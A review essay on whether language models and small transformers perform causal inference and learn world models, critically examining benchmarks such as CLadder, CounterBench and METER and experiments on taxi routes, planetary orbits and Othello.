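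Early tests mixed causal reasoning with recall of causal knowledge. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could tell which of two named variables causes the other in 97 percent of the pairs in a standard collection, 13 points better than the best algorithms working from measurements. This was mostly a test of knowledge, since a model can infer the answer from names like "altitude" and "temperature", and GPT-4 could also recite much of the collection. Corr2Cause, which Roy and Parbhoo later enlarged, replaced the names with letters. When Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, 17 language models did little better than guessing. Fine-tuned models did much better, until the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from news articles that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did clearly worse on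 it than on older tests, and Chi and colleagues concluded that the models were limited to shallow reasoning that draws on causal knowledge stored in their parameters.

### A CLadder question and its solution

CLadder, another 2023 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, became the best-known test of causal inference. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three levels of the ladder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how a program computes each answer from a causal graph and a query, and templates then turn everything into English. At the time, GPT-4 scored 62 percent and Meta's first LLaMA model scored 44 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

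*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) includes several CLadder questions, one of which is roughly as follows. Among patients not assigned a drug treatment, 71 percent have low cholesterol and 48 percent have a sister. Among those assigned it, 76 percent have low cholesterol and 8 percent have a sister. Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol?

The story is absurd on purpose, so that medical knowledge is no help. In the graph behind it, assignment affects whether a patient has a sister, having a sister affects cholesterol, and something unobserved affects both. This hidden cause makes it misleading to compare patients who have sisters with patients who don't. But assignment does not depend on the hidden cause, and it can affect cholesterol only through sisters. Let b be the change in the probability of low cholesterol that having a sister produces, and assume it is the same for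 everyone. Then

0.76 − 0.71 = b × (0.08 − 0.48),

so b is −0.125. Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, and the answer is "no".

The correct answer is "no". Someone who compared only the first two numbers would see a rise from 71 to 76 and answer "yes", while someone who thought the idea silly would answer correctly without using the numbers.

### The audit of CLadder

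By 2026, models that reason at length before answering were scoring above 90 percent on CLadder, and many researchers had cited such scores as evidence that language models can do causal inference. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined whether the scores support that conclusion. They generated 9,866 questions with CLadder's own program, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers, and then looked for patterns that the program builds into every set of questions.

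The questions contain many patterns that help predict the answer. For many questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough, even when it lists as many as seven probabilities. The direction of the effect is also often the same for every question that uses a particular story. The simplest pattern is in the questions on collider bias, which concern two independent causes of the same effect. The answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" when it asks whether one does not affect the other.

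To test how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, some comparisons and products of these, and whether the question contained certain words and phrases. It correctly answered 87 percent of questions it had not seen. Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when nothing else affects both treatment and outcome, so not every success of this kind bypasses causal reasoning. But the forest was not given the graph, so it could not determine when the method was correct.

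Language models learn the patterns quickly too. Four open models that had scored between 52 and 64 percent all passed 80 percent after fine-tuning on 2,000 public CLadder questions and 94 percent after 16,000. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. Developers may have unintentionally trained commercial models on the same material, since many public repositories contain copies of CLadder. Another group noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing text in the style of CLadder without being asked.

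A high score on CLadder is therefore not enough to show that a model can do causal inference. Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that the strongest models most likely get their scores by exploiting these patterns. Their results by question type make that conclusion doubtful, at least for models that reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | All questions | Effect on the treated | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
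|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 76.3 | 82.4 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 91.7 | 88.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 81.4 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7 | 88.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 84.4 | 84.1 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.5 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

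Deterministic counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a world that runs on fixed rules. The forest did no better than chance on them, but the two newest models, with reasoning on, got more than 93 percent right. The forest was almost perfect on the questions about collider bias and about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, because their patterns are so simple. The models did worse than the forest on these questions, and in some cases barely better than chance. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns in training should have done best on them.

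CLadder's wording may explain some of the failures on collider bias. Each question describes a correlation within a selected group and asks either whether it means that one thing affects the other or whether it means that there is no effect. A careful reader could answer "no" to both versions because the correlation implies neither, but half of these answers would be wrong according to the answer key.

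Reasoning also raised the overall scores by 9 to 15 points. A model that only recognised familiar kinds of question would gain little from reasoning through them. The scores also don't seem to depend much on the words in the questions. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 percent on CLadder questions with nonsense names and 95.2 percent on those whose causal relations contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones. The models may still rely on subtler patterns that the forest's features don't capture, but nobody has yet identified any.

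### Deleting the graph and the numbers

Clarke and colleagues also tested five frontier models by deleting the background, the causal graph, or both from the questions. A question missing both may have no definite answer, but the deletions lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers infer that the models were not doing formal causal inference, which would have required the graph.

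But a competent reasoner can often guess the missing graph, because CLadder generally supplies the numbers that the correct formula needs. Anyone trained in statistics who read the cholesterol question without its graph would wonder why it gives the effect of assignment on both sisters and cholesterol, and would probably recognise the standard set-up for estimating an effect despite a hidden cause. Other questions provide only two probabilities. In one, an alarm rings for 42 percent of people who don't drink coffee and for 66 percent of those who do. Without a graph, a reader would naturally assume that there is no hidden cause and correctly answer that coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing. Removing the graph should therefore cause a small loss of accuracy for a good statistician as well as for a model that ignores the graph. A better test would keep the numbers and swap in a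 graph that reverses the answer.

In a second set of deletions, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models lost more accuracy but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers had expected 50 percent accuracy in all three cases, because nobody can calculate the answer from what remains.

That expectation is too low. Suppose the answer to a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and both are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one of them can be right 75 percent of the time by guessing that it is the larger if it is above one half and the smaller otherwise.

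Some questions can still be answered when all the numbers are missing. Those on collider bias can be answered from the graph alone, and deterministic counterfactuals depend on rules rather than probabilities. These two types make up about 14 percent of the questions. A model that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score about 57 percent, which explains only part of the accuracy above chance. Knowing the usual direction of an effect in the real world could account for some of the remainder, as could patterns learned from CLadder. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and how a model guesses at an unanswerable question is weak evidence of how it answers the original.

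In a further experiment, researchers removed one token at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2. Each question asked for an overall probability, which requires averaging two conditional probabilities. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly in only 8 percent of attempts, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100 percent. This is strong evidence that its answers depended on irrelevant wording.

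This finding probably applies only to answers given without reasoning. The paper calls the model GPT-5.2, the same name it uses for the version with reasoning off. That version got 75 percent of these questions right, while the version with reasoning on got 99 percent, which leaves little room for such failures. The paper also does not state which five models were used in the deletion experiments or whether reasoning was on. Repeating those experiments with reasoning on and reading the models' output would show whether they restored the missing graph or ignored it.

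### Scores at chance on CounterBench

For the audit's last argument, Clarke and colleagues gave seven GPT models 1,200 questions from CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions about things with invented names, and asked for one-word answers. The models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, where guessing gives 50, while the random forest scored 79.1. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the skill the models show on CLadder does not carry over to a very similar test.

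Two of the runs had reasoning on, and in these GPT-5.5 scored 50.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 percent. The one-word format cannot fully explain these scores, because both models could work through a question before answering. It is odd that they scored about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 48.6 percent, because they did far better than it on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type most like CounterBench. On those, both scored over 93 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52 percent.

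CounterBench's published results make the scores even harder to explain. CounterBench also reports poor results for most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it reports 93 percent accuracy for a procedure that takes a model through the problem step by step, nearly 20 percent better than other ways of prompting the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions can therefore be answered, and the labels in the published version must be mostly consistent. It is hard to believe that a much stronger 2026 model that reasons before it answers would score no better than chance.

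A mistake in the experiment is a more likely reason. If someone had matched the answers to the wrong questions, for example, every model would score about 50 percent. The models might also interpret the questions differently from the answer key. When two things can each cause a third, a model and the key may differ on whether one is enough or both are necessary, and the model will then lose marks even if its reasoning is sound. The published scores don't show which of these happened, if either did. Reading a few dozen of the models' answers alongside the key would probably show which.

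Clarke and colleagues describe the forest's performance as transfer, which suggests that they trained it on CLadder, but they don't specify the data. If they did use CLadder, it is surprising that the forest was right about four-fifths of the time on CounterBench, because it did no better than guessing on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. If they used CounterBench, the score shows that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own and is not evidence of transfer. The four open models fine-tuned on CLadder did improve on CounterBench, from about 50 percent to between 59 and 72 percent. If the commercial models had absorbed the same patterns during training, one would expect a similar improvement. Clarke and colleagues note that the commercial models do not seem to rely on what the forest and the fine-tuned models learned, which counts against their own account of the CLadder scores.

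Their practical advice holds regardless. They recommend keeping a test's generator secret or else always reporting how well a simple model does after training on the public questions.

### Tests designed to block shortcuts

Yu and Zhou tried to measure how much models rely on the names of variables. They replaced the names in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" X₂, and left the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. A model that calculates the answer from the numbers should do equally well on both versions. On questions about interventions, nine open models with 70 billion or more parameters averaged 64.2 percent with the original names and 57.5 percent with placeholders. The gap was largest for stories on which people have firm opinions. In a group of five smaller models, it was 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. Replacing the names made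 no difference on questions that originally used nonsense names.

When the models had to answer at once with a single word, they did little better than chance on questions about interventions, and much of their success came from the names. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, lost only 3.2 points, and GPT-5.5 scored equally well on ordinary and nonsense stories. Together, these results suggest that models rely on names mainly when they must answer without calculating.

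Even 3 points may be an overestimate, because the replacement damages some questions. In the example about coffee and the alarm, the data still mention people who "drink coffee", but the question is about "X₂ coffee". In another example, freckles are X₃ in the data, but the question is about X₂. Yu and Zhou attribute little of the effect to bad grammar, because the effect is concentrated in particular types of question and story.

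They also replaced the nouns with symbols in two tests of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE, where the nine large models lost 30 and 18 points. These losses reveal very little about causal reasoning, because removing the nouns takes away the knowledge that the questions were meant to test. For example, a question about what would have happened if a woman had touched a fire becomes unanswerable when it asks about X₁ touching X₂. CLadder questions can still be answered without their nouns because the numbers contain all the necessary information.

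Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, write pairs of similar questions that are about the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question asks whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is "no" because the monsoon causes both. The second asks whether the monsoon will cause the increase in both, and the answer is "yes". One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that gives each test question the answer of the most similar training question will be wrong every time. Other pairs use the same two templates with different causal relations that reverse the answers, so the template alone doesn't determine the answer either.

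On CausalFlip, fine-tuning on answers alone worked poorly, and adding intermediate reasoning steps to the training worked better. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text before the reasoning, models that wrote out their steps lost more accuracy than models trained to answer without writing them. These results compare fine-tuning methods, so they provide little evidence about what pretraining alone achieves. CausalFlip also tests knowledge as much as inference, because its questions don't state the causal graph and a model must already know, for example, that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams.

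*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use causal relations described in a text. Each of its 4,145 short passages comes with three five-option questions, one at each of three levels. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while damage to the heart spread. The questions ask what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage at the first examination would have reduced the damage. To prevent models from answering from general knowledge, the researchers kept only causes and effects that three advanced models did not connect without the passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without examples in the prompt.

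| | Cause or effect in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The small Qwen model finds stated causes as well as a model eight times its size, but it is much worse at predicting the effects of changes. The first column therefore mostly measures reading, while the other two require more than that. Every level uses the same passages, so differences between passages cannot explain the drop.

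An error under METER's rules does not necessarily show faulty causal reasoning, however. In about half of its mistakes on counterfactual questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose a statement that the passage neither contains nor implies. An example would be that reopening the artery halves the patient's risk of death. A model that chooses such an option has gone beyond the text, perhaps by using medical knowledge, but is not necessarily wrong about what reopening an artery does. More than a quarter of its counterfactual mistakes contradicted the passage or the question, and these are better evidence of faulty causal reasoning. Some mistakes also come from overlooking the relevant sentences. When Li and colleagues pointed out those sentences in the prompt, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose by 4.6 points.

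*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 220 open questions with no fixed answers, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, breaks each response into claims and causal links, judges whether the response supports each link, and grades the whole response against a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Causal links were better supported in answers about science and technology, where GPT-5.5 scored 73 on this measure, than in answers about history and society, where it scored 57.

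Wang and colleagues read these scores as a sign that fluent stories often conceal weak causal reasoning. But the score for links measures how explicitly a response states its reasoning, and they acknowledge that it does not fully assess whether the causal claims are true. A historian who left obvious steps unstated would also score lower. There are no scores for people, so it is unclear whether 65 is low.

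### How people do on similar questions

People also make mistakes about causes, and psychologists have studied one kind closely. In the street example, rain and the cleaning truck are independent causes of a wet pavement. Someone who sees that the pavement is wet should put the probability of rain at 81 percent. If they then learn that the truck came by, they should lower it back to 30 percent, because the truck already explains the water. Psychologists call this adjustment explaining away. People tend to adjust too little, and they often treat the two causes as connected even when they know nothing about the effect.

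Dettki, Wu and Rehder asked more than 20 language models and a group of people to make the same 11 judgments about a graph of this shape. Most models did not share these two human biases. They applied the stated graph more like a rule, while people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Many models handled abstract names and irrelevant text better when they wrote out their reasoning.

Most of the models erred less than people in these respects, judged by the stated graph, yet few would conclude that people have no causal model of rain and wet streets. The human answers may be sensible, since real causes often share a common cause that nobody mentions, and someone who suspects one is right to treat them as related. If people are making a mistake, it is that they answer a question about a slightly different graph. The same could be true of a language model that fills in a graph the experimenters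 deleted, or goes beyond the facts in a METER passage.

Wrong answers alone don't show that a language model lacks a causal model. The kinds of questions it gets wrong are more informative. In 2025 Robertson and Wolff asked language models about the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, meaning how much a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The models' estimates were slightly better than chance and rose with the number of pulleys, so the models may have been counting pulleys. They were fairly good at telling a working system from a jumble of parts, with an F1 score of 0.8. But when the alternative was a properly connected system that passed no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. We would expect this pattern if the models checked only whether the parts looked connected and didn't trace the force along the rope. These errors are better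 evidence against a causal model of pulleys than a low average score would be, though the models tested are now well out of date.

The errors GPT-5.2 made when a single token was missing also differ from the usual human ones. A person who knows how to average two probabilities may make arithmetic mistakes, especially with awkward numbers, but will not reliably switch to the wrong answer because "hard-working" has become "working". However, a person would normally take a moment to do the calculation, while GPT-5.2 apparently had to answer immediately. A fairer comparison would be with people who have to answer as soon as they finish reading.

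## Tests of extrapolation from a known world to new tasks

The causal graph behind the text on the internet is too large for anyone to write down, so it is hard to say what a language model should have learned from that text. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a small world whose rules they know exactly, training a network on data from it, and then giving the network a task that the data did not contain. A network that has learned the rules should do well on the new task. If it has only learned patterns specific to the old task, it will probably make mistakes, which can show what it learned.

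### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters and never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under randomly varying traffic, and one from random wandering.

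By the usual tests, all three had learned the map. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations at least 91 percent of the time. Their routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid 96 to 99 percent of the time.

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. Two different boards may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a good test has to compare long sequences of moves.

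The experimenters use two tests. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination ahead. The experimenters sample 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route, then check whether the network gives every turn in them a probability of at least 1 percent after the second route. The pair fails if any turn falls below that threshold. The distinction test takes two different situations and looks at continuations that are legal in only one of them. It measures how many of these the network also treats as legal in only one.

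The last column below gives the share of valid routes when the experimenters replaced 10 percent of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The compression test is strict. If 2 percent of continuations failed at random, a network with a nearly perfect map would fail on about 45 percent of pairs and score 0.55. But Vafa and colleagues found that the scores hardly depended on how many continuations they sampled, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain pairs of routes. The detours are also a practical test without a threshold, and two of the three networks failed it badly.

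This does not contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent able to reach many goals must contain a world model. The theorem assumes the agent succeeds at every goal, including goals that take the driver off the shortest route. A network that only follows shortest routes does not need most of the map.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random walks. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so occasional random errors can't explain the result. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) objects that a map reconstructed from a network's output can't show what caused the errors. The network might store an accurate map but lose track of its position or choose turns badly. Examining the activations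 could distinguish these explanations, but the output alone shows that the network as a whole is unreliable.

A different training objective seems to help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi rides for networks trained to predict their own next internal state. Its version of the test measures whether the network produces identical continuations after both routes, so the score is not directly comparable with those above.

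The type of data mattered in the board game Othello as well. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal when the experimenters replaced 10 percent of its moves. A network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and played at least 96 percent of its games legally at every rate of replacement. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games leave out most of what can happen on a board. Networks learn more about the effects of actions from random play and random wandering, perhaps because both resemble an experiment in which actions are chosen at random.

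Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model makes the same judgments about further statements when given two equivalent sets of clues. This score is weaker evidence of an incoherent world model than it looks. Each test used up to five statements, and the model failed the test if its judgments differed on any of them, so a model that misjudged one statement in six at random would score about 0.20. The models tested are also long out of date.

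### The inductive bias probe

A network might make incoherent predictions on its original task and still have learned something useful for other tasks, or the reverse. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore measure a network's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when it has to extrapolate from little data. They reason that a small dataset never determines how to extrapolate, so how a learner extrapolates reflects its own assumptions. For example, a physicist who knows Newton's laws will extrapolate in a way that fits them.

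Suppose φ(x) is the state of the world after history x. The experimenters give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on a small dataset D of histories and labels. They then record its prediction m_D(x) for histories outside the dataset, and repeat the procedure with new random labels. Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

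R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if histories that lead to the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if histories that lead to different states often get different predictions. Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the simplest world in the study to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on the first. The table shows made-up predictions from a network after fine-tuning on each of the four possible labellings of the pads.

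| Calls | Pad | Labels 0 and 0 | Labels 0 and 1 | Labels 1 and 0 | Labels 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay, right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Histories that end on the same pad get the same prediction in 6 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. Histories that end on different pads get the same prediction in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that used only the frog's position would score 1 on R-IB, and 0.5 on D-IB because random labels for the two pads match half the time. The network's mistake is visible in the rows, where the two histories that begin with "right" always get the same prediction even though they end on different pads. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

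When the outputs are numbers, exact agreement is too much to ask, so the general version of the probe measures how well the prediction for one history can be predicted from the prediction for another:

I(x, x′) = − min over h of E_D[ loss( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ]

Here h is any function from a chosen family. In the simplest case, h leaves the prediction unchanged, and I is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The experimenters also calculate I for an "oracle", a learner that is given the true state and is restricted to functions of it. They sort pairs of histories by the oracle's value and plot the network's average value against the oracle's. A network that extrapolates like the oracle would produce a diagonal line.

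### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The main experiment is modeled on the step from Kepler, who could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, to Newton, who later explained those shapes by a force. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the positions.

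They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network's results were far from the oracle's diagonal. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

In a second test, the network had to predict the force itself. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got a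 different formula for each, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They have weaker evidence for this than for the claim that its force predictions are bad. The five galaxies were random samples of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If a search finds five unrelated formulas for samples of one function, the most likely reason is that no short formula fits that function well.

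The comparison with the oracle may also be unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so a network given only positions can't infer the mass, while the oracle is given it. However, in the test on our solar system, each planet's forces were scaled to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of its mass, and the network still failed. It also did poorly when Vafa and colleagues trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses and revealed two outputs from every test orbit.

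Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Every bin was a separate token with a random starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear map from the published network's token vectors to the true coordinates explained only 86 percent of the variance. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

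Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. A network that saw up to 100 earlier positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the network was limited to the last two positions, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The network that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

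The difference matters for causal questions. If a rocket pushed the planet, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would give the wrong path, while a rule that calculates the force at the current position would still work. Liu and colleagues expect such an advantage in unfamiliar conditions but did not test it, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network failed. Their probe result for the force is less surprising than it seems. Over a short time step, a planet's acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of its previous, current and next positions. The network receives the first two and has to predict the third, so a linear probe could find the components of the force in any such network that predicts well.

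Vafa and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on a related task. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law, so they failed to recognise where it applied.

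### Legal moves in Othello

All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested did well on the probe when the frog had few lily pads, but scores fell as they added pads. With five pads, a pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of what it has read, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For Othello, pretraining meant learning to predict the next move in up to 20 million games. The table compares networks with and without this pretraining. The last column covers a separate task, judging from the moves whether black or white has more discs on the board.

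| Network | R-IB without → with pretraining | D-IB without → with pretraining | Accuracy on the disc task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

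All the pretrained networks chose legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, yet none came close to a perfect score on the probe. To find out what they used instead of the board, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct it. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The probe results showed the same tendency. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. The other four types of network also confused boards more often when the legal moves were the same.

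This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move. In the street example, a network trained only to predict whether people carry umbrellas could treat rain and a mistaken forecast of rain as the same state. It would predict umbrellas correctly but be wrong about whether the pavement is wet.

However, these networks must learn more than how to group boards by their legal moves. Two boards that currently have the same legal moves usually allow different moves later, so a network that stored only the current legal moves would fail the distinction test of 2024. The network trained on synthetic Othello games passed it with a recall of 1.00, and probes can read the board from such networks. The network probably stores much of the board, but when fine-tuned on a few examples, it learns to use the legal moves first.

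### Does fine-tuning on a few examples measure what a network knows?

The probe measures what a network learns easily, which may differ from what it has stored. Vafa and colleagues would accept this, since they define a world model by its effect on new learning. But their scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. When they increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A single pair of scores is therefore weak evidence of how much of the board a network has learned.

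Random labels are a further difficulty. Most useful properties of a board change little when one disc changes colour, so a network that stored every square accurately might reasonably predict similar labels for similar boards, and this would lower its score on the probe. A low R-IB is harder to explain this way, because a network that used only the board would make the same predictions for two histories that lead to the same board. But a transformer also has access to the moves, and with random labels and 100 examples, it may fit the data by using them.

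The effect of pretraining looks very different on the disc task, which does not use random labels. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 points, even though its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell. Pretraining also improved every network's accuracy on two other tasks about the position of the discs. So the networks had learned something about the board useful for new tasks, and the probe missed much of it.

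Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores also do better on these three tasks. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same values with a minus sign, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. An RNN without pretraining, which has an extremely high ratio and low accuracy, accounts for much of this, but the correlations are still negative when it is excluded. The results therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks, at least when the scores are combined this way.

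The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* raises a different objection, that the orbit network is not a foundation model in the usual sense of a large model trained on varied data for many uses. A network trained only on planetary positions has little need to represent force, since knowing the orbit is enough to predict them. For a model also trained on falling apples, tides and rockets, one law of gravity might be simpler to learn than many separate patterns. The experiments show that accurate prediction in one narrow domain doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general law, but they don't test the effect of broader training.

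### Language models in invented causal worlds

The same design works for language models if researchers invent a causal system and describe it in words. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes an early version. The researchers used a known causal graph to generate text about invented events, including which event came first and what would have happened otherwise. They fine-tuned language models on the text and then asked which events cause which. Because the models learned about the events through parameter updates, this test is closer to pretraining than one that puts all the information in the prompt.

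*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) extends the design to interventions. Each world has a known causal graph, and each variable is determined by its causes through a rule built from "and", "or" and "not". The researchers turned samples from the world into text, fine-tuned language models on it, and tested them on simple predictions and on questions about associations and interventions. The models learned individual rules, and they handled changes in how often events occur if the training text included some examples of those changes. They had trouble combining rules into new causal chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they had learned in one task to another.

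In the street example, such a model might learn from one set of texts that rain wets the pavement and from another that wet pavements are slippery, but fail to predict that rain makes people slip. It would have each link right but lack the main advantage of an SCM, which is that the links combine. The study concludes that the models lack an accurate internal causal model. This seems right for the invented worlds, but fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, and a model may combine facts it has seen in thousands of pretraining contexts better than rules it has just learned.

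Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained a small transformer from scratch, which allowed control over all its data. The test consisted of 50 worlds in which a hidden cause makes X and Y negatively correlated although raising X actually raises Y. The network saw four records from a world and had to predict Y after an intervention on X. Increasing the share of interventions in the training data did not improve its answers about the direction of the effect when the records were all observations. The kind of record mattered much more:

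| Records shown | Correct direction | Nearly no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

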